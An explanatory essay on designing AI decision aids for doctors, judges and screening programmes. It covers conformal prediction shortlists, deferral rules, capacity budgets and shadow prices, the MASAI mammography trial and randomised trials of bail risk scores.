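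Sokol and colleagues give a reason to prefer this kind of help, arguing that most "decision support" presents doctors with ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgement. They say the two most common faults behind diagnostic errors are anchoring (sticking to a first impression) and premature closure (reaching a conclusion before considering the necessary evidence). A list of findings that count against the favoured diagnosis could help with both. But a doctor who asks only about that diagnosis, and reads mainly the supporting evidence, may become more certain of a mistaken diagnosis. Sokol and colleagues do not test such a system.

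Doctors may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a second blood marker measures the same inflammation as the first. It would triple the odds on its own, but it adds nothing once the first result is known. A doctor who triples the odds for each marker reaches 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%. With the costs used earlier, that doctor admits a patient who should stay under observation. A well-built risk score would account for the overlap. Evaluative AI therefore suits decisions where the doctor has time and knows a lot that isn't in the record, but it is a poor choice when the main difficulty is combining many related measurements.

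### Recommending one option

A system can recommend an option by combining a prediction with how bad each error would be, as in the hospital example, or by imitating past decisions. The doctor then accepts or overrides the recommendation. This takes little effort when the recommendation is right, but the doctor may accept a wrong one. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which 30 doctors in training worked through cardiology cases with suggestions from software. The doctors' accuracy rose when the suggestion was right and fell when it was wrong, and they followed suggestions more often when the software displayed high confidence.

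Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, looked at when this problem gets worse. In one experiment, 47 people read short biographies and guessed each person's profession with AI recommendations. Some did all 50 tasks in one session, while others did ten sessions of five tasks with breaks of at least an hour. As the tasks went on, both groups agreed with the AI more often, including when it was wrong, and spent less time on each decision. Since breaks didn't prevent this, Zhang suggests that both fatigue and familiarity with the system may be responsible.

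Developers often add an explanation, such as highlighting the words in a biography that most influenced the AI. In a second experiment with 200 people, explanations made participants less likely to accept wrong recommendations when decisions were easy. This benefit shrank as decisions became harder, and in the hardest ones explanations tended to make participants more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Someone who has an idea of the answer can use an explanation to check it, but someone with no idea has little to rely on except the recommendation. A third experiment measured mental workload using brain recordings from 34 people and found no significant effect of explanations. The participants were lay people doing simple tasks, so experts may respond differently.

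Zhang also talked to professional pilots about software that would help them divert a flight to another airport. They would not trust it blindly, but they thought questioning each recommendation would burden them more than it helped. Zhang therefore proposes supporting the steps that lead up to the choice, in pieces pilots can use as needed, and introducing a recommendation only towards the end.

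### Building a shortlist

A shortlist can be useful when the system can't reliably pick the right answer but can rule out some wrong ones. A prediction set is a shortlist built to contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases. The usual way to build one, conformal prediction, works with any model that assigns each option a probability.

Suppose the hospital wants a list that contains the right option for 90% of patients. It first needs past cases in which somebody has established the right option, and hindsight is a bad guide. With the costs used earlier, admission turns out best for every ill patient and home for every healthy one. Observation would therefore never count as right, even for patients at medium risk. Suppose instead that a panel of senior doctors has agreed on the right option in each past case, given what was known at the time. The hospital then does the following:

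1. It sets aside 99 of these cases, which must not be among those used to train the model.
2. It scores each case as one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. If the model gave that option 0.70, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model considered the right option unlikely.
3. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. Suppose this is 0.85.
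4. For a new patient, it keeps every option whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

Suppose the model gives a new patient probabilities of 0.10 for home, 0.62 for observation and 0.28 for admission. The list is then "observe or admit", and the doctor chooses between them.

In general, with *n* past cases and a permitted error rate of α, the hospital takes the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. For a 90% target with fewer than nine past cases, that position is past the end of the list, so the method keeps every option.

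If the panel also judged the new patient, there would be a 100th score. The method works because this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, provided the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the right option is on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives general bounds for this chance, which are 90% and 91% with 99 past cases.

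### What the 90% covers

The guarantee is an average over similar cases, so it does not mean that each patient's list has a 90% chance of containing the right option. Suppose the lists contain the right option for 95% of 900 straightforward patients, but for only 45% of 100 patients with complicated histories. The overall rate is 90%, even though most patients in the second group get a list without the right option. Hullman and colleagues report that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe the guarantee as "personalized".

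A hospital can apply the method separately to each group it cares about if it has enough past cases in every group. No method can guarantee the rate for each individual patient without assumptions about how the data arise.

The 90% is also an average over the sets of 99 past cases that the hospital might have drawn. With any one set, the true rate will typically be a few percentage points higher or lower (the standard deviation is about three points). Reducing the standard deviation to one point would take roughly 900 cases. The guarantee no longer holds if the patients change, for example because a new disease spreads, since the new patient then doesn't come from the same population as the past ones.

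The list does not show which option is more likely, even though the model in the example gave observation more than twice the probability of admission. The method also treats all omissions alike. If the probabilities had been 0.55 for home, 0.33 for observation and 0.12 for admission, it would have removed admission, regardless of how much that could harm a patient who needed it.

The same problem arises if the list contains diagnoses instead of actions. Suppose a patient has a 5% risk of illness, but the list includes both "ill" and "healthy" because the hospital set a very high target. A cautious doctor might choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Those losses are 100 for sending the patient home, 20 for observation and 10 for admission, so this doctor admits the patient. With the 5% figure, the doctor could have worked out that observation has a lower expected loss (3.85)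 than admission (9.5). Lists of diagnoses may be more useful for checking that nothing dangerous has been missed. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians said they would use such lists to rule out critical conditions before a risky treatment.

### Making people choose from the list

A hospital can require doctors to choose from the shortlist or let them go outside it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared the two approaches with 2,751 people recruited online. Together they gave 194,407 answers, sorting 1,200 photographs distorted with visual noise into 16 categories, such as dog, truck or clock. Participants could choose only from the shortlisted categories under forced use, but could also click "Other" and pick a different one under optional use.

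People choosing among all 16 categories were right 76.0% of the time, and the image classifier used to make the shortlists was right 84.8% of the time. The paper plots accuracy with the shortlists as curves but gives no number for the best setting. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares both authors, counts the experiment among those in which people with a shortlist did better than either people alone or the classifier alone. At every competitive setting, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the shortlist than when using it was optional.

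Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by comparing two counts from optional use. People found the right answer when it was missing from the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was listed. This comparison is not quite fair, because some of those wrong answers were also on the list, so people could have made the same mistakes under forced use. The direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence.

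When people must choose from the list, they are certain to be wrong if it leaves out the right answer, even if they recognise the object at once. If the lists contain the right answer 90% of the time, accuracy is limited to about 90%. Aiming for a higher percentage raises this limit but makes the lists longer. In the experiment, people made more mistakes with longer lists unless the picture was easy, so the best length has to be found by trial.

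With 120 past images, there were 120 possible cut-offs to compare. To avoid testing each one, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it. One answer then gives information about many cut-offs, so roughly seven well-chosen trials can cover all 120. The assumption can't be checked directly, because someone who has already seen an image can't judge it for the first time again with a different list. But people were more accurate on average with shorter lists, as the assumption implies.

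These results do not justify forcing doctors to choose from a list. The participants had no information that the classifier lacked, and every mistake counted the same. Suppose the hospital's model gives 0.88 to home, 0.08 to observation and 0.04 to admission, so the list has only one entry. If doctors had to choose from the list, a doctor who had seen that the patient can barely stand could not act on that observation, and the decision for that patient would be fully automated. If the list were optional, the doctor could override it, but doctors would probably also depart from it more often without good reason.

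### Why the most likely answers may not make the best list

Conformal prediction gives a person a list of the answers to which the model assigns the highest probabilities. De Toni and colleagues show that this can be the wrong list for the person using it. In their example, three answers have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. If the first answer is right, the person can't recognise it and picks at random from the list. If the second or third is right, the person mistakes it for the first answer 40% of the time but never confuses the second and third with each other.

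| Shortlist | Chance that the person is right |
|---|---|
| First only | 40% |
| First and second | 41% |
| All three | 49% |
| Second and third | 60% |

The best list leaves out the most likely answer and keeps the other two. The correct answer is on this list 60% of the time, and the person always picks it when it is. Conformal prediction can never produce this list, because it adds answers in order from most to least probable.

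De Toni and colleagues prove that no efficient method can find the best list in every case, assuming P ≠ NP, a standard conjecture in computer science. They propose a faster method that adds answers one at a time according to how much each improves the person's estimated accuracy. This method needs data on how often the people who will use the list mistake each answer for each other one. It also optimises only accuracy, so if the first answer stood for a dangerous disease, the "best" list would make the person miss every case of it.

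### Shortlists for a series of decisions

Straitouri and colleagues extended the idea to decisions that affect later ones. They had 1,600 people play a game about containing a wildfire on a grid of 100 squares. At each step, the player put out the fire in one burning square, and the fire could then spread from the others to healthy squares nearby.

An AI agent scored every burning square from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to put it out. The system offered the player only the squares whose scores were within a chosen distance of the highest score. At a distance of 1, players could choose any burning square, and at a distance close to 0, they could choose only the highest-scoring square. The system also added a little randomness to the scores so that small changes in the distance would change the average result only slightly.

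Players did best at a distance of about 0.1. Their average result, based on how many squares caught fire, was 29.65% better than without help and 2.31% better than the agent's result when it played alone. This is complementarity, but most of the improvement over unaided players came from the agent, which was already much better than they were. Straitouri and colleagues also chose the best distance after seeing the results for many distances, which may exaggerate the small gain over the agent. They call the task a toy game and use the same distance in every situation, whereas a doctor's knowledge might be worth much more for some patients than for others.

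The possible distances range from allowing almost no choice to allowing complete choice, so the best of them should on average do no worse than either the agent or the players alone. A hospital that tuned a shortlist in this way might find that the best setting was at one end of the range, which would be a reason either to automate the decision or to drop the shortlist.

### Learning when to defer

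The simplest deferral rule is to give the doctor the cases in which the system is least confident, such as the 277 doubtful admissions in the Decision2Care study. But this rule does not account for whether the doctor would do any better on them.

A learned rule estimates how both would perform. For each past case, the developer needs the record, the system's choice, the doctor's choice and the loss that each choice would bring. One model learns to predict the system's loss from the record, and another learns to predict the doctor's. The system passes on a new case when:

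doctor's predicted loss + cost of the doctor's time < system's predicted loss

For the 100 patients with identical records, the software chose observation, which gave an average loss of 4.7 per patient. The doctor who noticed which patients could barely stand had an average loss of 3.2, so the system should pass all 100 to that doctor if the doctor's time adds less than 1.5 per patient to the loss. The doctor with the groundless feeling had an average loss of 9.8, so with that doctor the system should make the decisions itself. The right rule for passing patients on therefore depends on the doctor as well as on the patients and the software.

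This method assumes that the person will decide future cases as they decided past ones. A new doctor may have different strengths. The same doctor may do worse when the system refers only difficult patients, since each takes longer and there are no ordinary ones to compare them with. The developer also faces the selective labels problem of having to estimate the loss from whichever choice nobody carried out. And if the system is confident but wrong, it decides the case itself, so no doctor sees the case and can notice the error.

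### Language models that ask for help

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem for agents built on large language models, which act on a user's behalf. The agent drafts an answer, then either uses it or asks a person or a tool for help and revises it. The aim is to ask as rarely as possible while limiting "missed support", cases where the agent acted alone although help would have improved the answer. If help would improve 100 of 1,000 answers and the limit is 10%, the agent may act alone in at most 10 of those 100.

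Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best rule is to ask whenever the chance that help would improve the answer exceeds some threshold. This differs from asking whenever the agent is unsure, since help is useless if the helper doesn't know either. In practice, nobody knows this chance in advance, so their method learns it as follows:

1. A scoring model estimates the chance that help would improve the draft.
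2. If the score reaches the threshold, the agent asks for help. If not, it still asks in a small random share of cases, such as one in ten.
3. When help improves an answer with a low score, the threshold falls, so the agent asks more often. When help improves an answer with a high score, the threshold rises slightly.
4. The scoring model also learns from each case in which the agent asked.

The random requests are necessary because when the agent acts alone, it gets no evidence of whether help would have changed its answer. With a 10% limit and random requests in one in ten low-scoring cases, a useful request in a low-scoring case moves the threshold 80 times as far as one in a high-scoring case, to make up for how few low-scoring cases the agent checks.

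Kiyani and colleagues tested the method with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics. The method produced far fewer requests for help than the model's own decisions did, with a similar or lower rate of missed support.

For tasks with a definite answer, Kiyani and colleagues count help as useful only when it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Help that turns a right answer into a wrong one therefore counts the same as help that changes nothing. This is reasonable when the help comes from a reliable database, but less so when it comes from a tired doctor. They also simplify by treating every request as an equal burden, although a full examination takes much more of a doctor's time than a quick question.

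In this arrangement, the agent still gives the final answer after a person helps, whereas under deferral the doctor would take over the case and choose.

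## Deciding under rules and limited capacity

Every request for a doctor's help takes time the doctor could spend on other patients, and an aid that considers one patient at a time can miss this. Two hospitals with the same patients and predictions may be right to make different choices if one has more beds or doctors.

### Hard rules and budgets

Unlike a hard rule, which applies to each case separately, a budget limits how often the decision-maker can use an option across all cases.

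Suppose a hospital has *n* patients and *B* observation beds, and let *C*ᵢ(*a*) be the expected cost of option *a* for patient *i*. The hospital has to choose an option *a*ᵢ for each patient so as to:

minimise *C*₁(*a*₁) + *C*₂(*a*₂) + … + *C*ₙ(*a*ₙ)

while giving every patient a permitted option and observing at most *B* patients. A hard rule shortens one patient's list of permitted options. Only the limit *B* connects the patients, and without it the doctor could simply pick the cheapest option for each of them.

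Suppose three patients arrive when the hospital has one observation bed and unlimited ward space. The costs come from the formulas in the earlier example (100*p* for home, 3 + 17*p* for observation and 10 − 10*p* for admission).

| Risk of illness | Send home | Observe | Admit | Gain from the bed over the next-best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 3.85 | 9.5 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 10 | 4.7 | 9 | 4.3 |
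| 20% | 20 | 6.4 | 8 | 1.6 |

Observation is the best option for all three patients, but there is only one observation bed. It should go to the 10% patient, for whom it makes the most difference. The 5% patient then goes home and the 20% patient goes to a ward, at a total cost of 17.7. Giving the bed to the riskiest patient would raise the total to 20.4. That patient has a good alternative, since admission costs only 1.6 more than observation. The 10% patient does not, because their risk of illness is too high for them to go home and too low to justify a ward.

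If the wards were also full, anyone without the observation bed would have to go home. The gains would then be 1.15, 5.3 and 13.6, so the bed should go to the riskiest patient. Ranking patients by risk therefore gives the right queue when the wards are full, but not when they have space.

Once the observation bed is taken, a single risk threshold of about 9.1% replaces the earlier two of 3.6% and 25.9%. The doctor should send home patients below it and admit the rest.

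### Patients who arrive one at a time

A doctor rarely sees all the candidates for a bed at once. If the 5% patient comes first, observation looks like the best option, and the bed is taken by the time the 10% patient arrives. One solution is to add a fixed amount, which economists call a shadow price, to the cost of observation. With a shadow price of 3, observation is the best option only for patients with a risk between 7.2% and 14.8%, so the doctor sends the 5% patient home and keeps the bed for the 10% patient. Any value between 1.6 and 4.3 would have the same effect here. The hospital can estimate the shadow price from earlier days' arrivals, and doctors can then account for other patients without knowing who they are.

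A budget is a maximum that doesn't have to be used up. If the only arrivals were a 2% patient and a 40% patient, the bed should stay empty, because observation is not the best option for either of them. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints* (2026) applies the same principle, selecting only people with an estimated benefit even if part of the budget goes unused.

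Rough estimates of gain may be enough for ranking people. In the three-patient example, the doctor could misjudge every gain by up to 1.3 and still give the bed to the right patient. Estimating a treatment's benefit to within ε in each of *M* groups generally takes a number of observations proportional to *M*/ε². Casacuberta and Hardt (2026) show in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* that, for natural distributions of benefits, a number proportional to *M*/ε is enough to allocate the treatment almost as well. If ε is 0.1, that is a tenth as many observations, ignoring constant factors. Their method also found nearly optimal allocations in data from several randomised trials.

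### What a rule costs, and who bears the cost

Suppose the hospital forbids doctors to send home anyone with a certain symptom, and a patient with that symptom has a 2% risk of illness. Sending the patient home has the lowest expected loss, 2, but the rule excludes it. The best remaining option is observation, at 3.34, or admission, at 9.8, if the observation bed is taken.

The rule can also affect patients it does not cover. If this patient, whose risk is 2%, joins the other three, giving them the bed saves 6.46, because the only alternative the rule permits is a ward. Giving the bed to the 10% patient saves only 4.3, so the plan with the lowest total cost now gives it to the patient with the lowest risk. The rule raises the total cost for the four patients from 19.7 to 25.34. The patient with the symptom accounts for 1.34 of the increase, and the 10% patient, who has to go to a ward, accounts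 for the other 4.3.

The rule may be justified despite these figures, because its purpose may be to protect patients from wrong estimates. Observing the patients it covers is right if more than 3.6% of them are actually ill. If the hospital has to admit them for lack of beds, the share must be above 9.1%. The people who set the rule can check these shares against the hospital's records. Other rules protect things that the costs leave out, such as a defendant's right to liberty. The calculation can then show how much the protection adds to those costs, but not whether the protection justifies the increase.

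People who set budgets can use the same method. For the original three patients, the first observation bed reduces the total loss by 4.3, a second by another 1.6 and a third by 1.15. Sending home a patient who has the illness counts as a loss of 100, so if every day were like this one, the first bed would do as much good as preventing one such error every 23 days. With the fourth patient present, the symptom rule raises the benefit of a second bed from 1.6 to 4.3. A manager might therefore compare the price of another bed with the benefit of keeping the rule as it is.

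### Better predictions or more capacity

Money spent on better software could instead pay for more beds or staff. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares these two uses for agencies that want to find the people in greatest need but can screen only some of the population. Its prediction-access ratio is the improvement from extra capacity divided by the improvement from better predictions.

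For example, suppose an employment office wants to find the 20% of jobseekers with the worst prospects and can interview 20% of all jobseekers. Its model explains 25% of the variation in outcomes. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, which include normal distributions, the interviews would reach about 44% of the target group. Interviewing 40% of jobseekers would raise this to about 69%, while keeping interviews at 20% but using a model that explained 45% of the variation would raise it to about 54%. The first gain is about 2.4 times the second, so the office should hire more interviewers unless that costs more than 2.4 times as much as improving the model.

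Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues find that small increases in capacity usually help more than small improvements in prediction, unless the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation. Most current systems explain about 20%. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers gave similar results. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) concludes that when resources are very scarce, expanding access helps far more than improving prediction, even if the model explains as little as 1% of the variation.

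The jobseeker study counts only how many of the worst-off an agency finds, and assumes that screening someone who does not need help does no harm. That assumption is reasonable for an interview but not for detention or surgery, where better predictions also spare people who should be left alone.

Improving the allocation of a scarce resource can also distract from the shortage. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that predictive systems can lend legitimacy to cost-cutting that keeps resources scarce, and that more resources might serve an organisation's goals better than a new way of allocating them. An analysis can show whether adding beds would be better only if it reports the value of another bed instead of treating *B* as fixed.

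### Human attention as a budget

Software can use up attention as well as save it. Liu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it produced alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Staff had to deal with each alert, which took time they could have spent on other patients.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat the division of work between doctors and an algorithm as a budget problem. The algorithm handles the cases in set *S* by itself, with an expected error of *g*(*x*) on case *x*. Doctors handle the cases in set *T*. Their expected error, *f*(*x*, *k*), depends on how many units of effort *k* they spend on the case, such as the number of doctors who look at it. With *B* units of effort available, the aim is to:

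minimise the sum of *g*(*x*) over *S* + the sum of *f*(*x*, *k*ₓ) over *T*, with the *k*ₓ adding up to at most *B*

The deferral rules described earlier also compare the doctor with the algorithm, but one case at a time. Here, a reading not needed for one case can be used for another.

As with deferral, it can be a mistake to send doctors the cases that are hardest for the algorithm. Suppose a clinic has 300 images, and its doctors have time to read 100.

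| Type of image (100 of each) | Algorithm's errors | Doctors' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred | 10 | 30 |
| Unusual | 5 | 2 |

If the doctors read the blurred images, where the algorithm makes the most errors, the clinic makes 36 errors in total, because the doctors are even worse at reading them. If the doctors read the clear images, the total is 16. The total is lowest, at 13, if they read the unusual images. Raghu and colleagues define the triage score as the doctors' error minus the algorithm's. The algorithm should take the cases with the highest scores, which here are the blurred images and then the clear ones.

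Doctors' errors also depend on how much effort they can give each case. If the clinic had enough doctors to read every image once but automated half of the images, two doctors could read each of the rest. Automating an easy case may therefore be worthwhile even if the algorithm is no better at it than a doctor, because the doctor can use the freed time to give a second opinion on a harder case.

Raghu and colleagues tested dividing cases between doctors and an algorithm, using photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors use these photographs to decide whether a person with diabetes needs to see a specialist about retinal damage. The researchers compared each decision with a diagnosis several doctors had reached through discussion. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. When the algorithm handled some images and doctors concentrated their readings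 on the rest, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. Doctors had a lower chance of error than the algorithm on only about 5% of the images, so the method depends on identifying those few images.

This simulation used existing readings and treated extra effort as averaging more doctors' answers, so it does not show how much doctors would gain from spending longer on an image. The researchers also trained models to predict which images each side would get wrong, but their predictions were far from perfect. Sorting the images by the true difference in error produced much better results.

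Some automation may be justified even if an organisation considers an algorithm's errors worse than a doctor's, for example because they are harder to notice and correct. Raghu and colleagues could identify a group of images, 44% of the total, on which the algorithm made no errors. But an algorithm that makes no errors in 1,000 cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.3%, so it may make errors in later cases.

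### The MASAI trial

A large Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used software to allocate radiologists' attention. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more, and radiologists were instructed to look at the marks only after reading the images themselves.

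The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading, between April 2021 and December 2022.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

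Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some may never have caused harm, although the number of low-grade early cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not rise.

A second reader mainly catches cancers that the first one misses, so the main risk was that more cancers would appear between screening rounds. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than with double reading, and the whole interval is below that limit. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared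 with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the interval-cancer result as a 12% reduction. The counts were 82 and 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that removing most second readings did not substantially increase interval cancers, but it does not establish that AI reduced them.

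The trial also cannot separate the benefits of the triage, the marks and the visible scores, since radiologists in the AI group had all three. For most examinations, the software alone determined whether there was a second reader, but radiologists decided whom to recall. They were instructed to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them. Automatic recall would have brought back about 400 more women. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and did not evaluate long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

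A Spanish trial went further and had no radiologist read low-risk examinations. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) applied this procedure and standard double reading to the same 31,301 women. Two radiologists with AI support read all the other examinations. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and the number of cancers found rose by 15.2%, but recalls rose by 14.8%, exceeding the trial's limit. Each recall takes up staff and equipment in a follow-up clinic, so some of the work saved in reading may return later.

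In November 2026, England launched a £10 million trial of AI tools in breast screening. The trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

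### Constraints that nobody has written down

All these methods need someone to state the options, the rules and the capacity, but staff often work with constraints that are not recorded in any database. A senior nurse may always keep one bed free for the evening, and software that counts the bed as available will fill it before then. The aims may also be unclear. Liu and colleagues describe research on how US housing authorities decide who gets help with rent first. The priority categories reflected a loose mix of values, including health needs, ties to the local community and ideas about who deserves help, rather than a formal statement of the programme's aims.

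Other limits are negotiable. A doctor who needs a second observation bed can phone another ward to borrow one, which a system that treats the number of beds as fixed will never suggest. With the three patients above, a second bed would save 1.6, so the call is worth making if its downside is smaller than that.

Conditions also change after the developer sets up the system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software on past examinations, then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites in England's health service without letting it affect care. The live cases differed enough from the past ones that the threshold had to be recalibrated. A shift like this could send far more examinations for a second reading than a hospital has the staff to handle.

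Developers can encode many of these constraints. They can mark the nurse's bed as reserved until six o'clock, add "ask another ward" to the list of options, and have the software update the number of free beds every minute. Software can keep track of a hundred beds better than a doctor can, and once the nurse's habit is a written rule, other staff can question it.

Some constraints are hard to encode even when everyone knows about them. The hospital can count its beds but does not know how long each patient will stay. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) cites a result by Sun that when the cost of treating each person is itself an estimate, no statistical rule can always both stay within budget and achieve the greatest possible benefit. Someone therefore has to decide whether it is worse to admit patients cautiously and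 leave some beds empty, or to admit more and sometimes run out of beds.

Leaving the unwritten constraints to staff carries its own risk. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the people who set an organisation's goals from those who decide individual cases. In an experiment with housing data, they trained models to balance accuracy against two fairness goals. Models that gave these goals quite different weights still made the same decision in at least 99% of cases. Staff who override only 1% of recommendations could therefore unintentionally replace the organisation's priorities with their own. The experiment used only 506 records and simulated the staff, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

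Staff who share the organisation's goals can also work against them, because each sees only some of the cases. A doctor in one department may reasonably give the last bed to a 5% patient without knowing that a 10% patient is waiting in another. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest showing staff up-to-date figures on decisions across the whole organisation. A shadow price that rises as beds fill up would give doctors much of the same information in one number.

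## How people use decision aids in practice

A shadow price, like any number shown to staff, can improve a decision only if they give it the right weight. Staff over-rely on a tool when they accept advice they had good reason to reject, and under-rely on it when they reject advice they had good reason to accept. Automation bias is a tendency towards over-reliance, in which people accept a system's wrong output even though their own judgement or other evidence was right. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

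*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms of automation bias. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, as when a doctor sends home an ill patient whom the software did not flag. They make commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a doctor admits a healthy patient because the software mistook an old scan for a new one.

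### What agreement rates hide

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports how often radiologists agreed with an AI system that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. They agreed in 84.1% of cases where the AI found a clot and 97.2% of cases where it found none. Like override rates, these figures alone don't show whether the radiologists relied on the AI too much or too little. The radiologists might also have given most of the same answers without it.

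To measure how much an aid influences people, researchers have to compare them with people who do not see it. To measure over-reliance, they have to make this comparison on the cases the aid gets wrong. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) found that clinicians were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong even when they had not seen its answer, presumably because those cases were harder. Suppose clinicians with an aid are right in 80% of the cases it gets right and 50% of the cases it gets wrong. If unaided clinicians are right in 55% of the cases the aid gets wrong, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by five percentage points, not 30.

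### Judges and risk scores

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of defendants released before trial. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. The study compares periods before and after a wider reform, so it cannot fully separate the effect of the scores from the effects of the reform's other changes.

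Kentucky later took the decision away from judges in some cases by automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that this cut their total hours in detention by 43% and raised the rate of missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points, with no clear effect on new arrests. This suggests that judges' discretion was one reason the scores had had so little effect, although the two policies covered different groups of defendants. The study doesn't show which policy was better, since that depends on how bad a missed court date is compared with time in jail.

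Two randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment provide stronger evidence. The assessment uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new offence and a new violent offence. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah. Each trial randomised whether the judge saw the assessment. The researchers had the recommendation for every case, so they could also measure how often judges' decisions matched recommendations they had not seen.

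| Who favoured release without cash bail | Wisconsin, advice hidden | Wisconsin, advice shown | Utah, advice hidden | Utah, advice shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge and tool | 54.1% | 57.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Neither | 15.8% | 18.2% | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| Only the tool | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Only the judge | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Showing judges the tool's advice raised their agreement with it by about six percentage points, from 70% to 76% in Wisconsin and from 42% to 48% in Utah. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway. When judges and the tool disagreed, the tool was usually harsher than the judge in Wisconsin and more lenient in Utah. Utah judges required cash bail in about 72% of the cases where they saw a recommendation to release, compared with 80% when they didn't see it.

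The selective labels problem makes it harder to establish whether the extra agreement improved decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around it by using the random assignment, which makes defendants who would behave well if released about equally common in both groups. Each of these defendants is either released or has to pay bail unnecessarily, and the court can observe only the first outcome. If showing the advice raises the share of defendants who are released and behave well by two percentage points, it must lower the share who pay unnecessarily by the same amount.

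By this method, the assessment made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. Following it in every case would have produced more false alarms than the judge's decisions did, and significantly more errors overall in predicting violent offences. In terms of the correction conditions described earlier, the judge corrected errors in the tool's recommendations, but using the tool did not significantly reduce the judge's own errors. These are interim data about a single judge, so they are weak evidence of how other judges would use the same scores. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, also found little overall effect, but it found suggestive evidence that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky.

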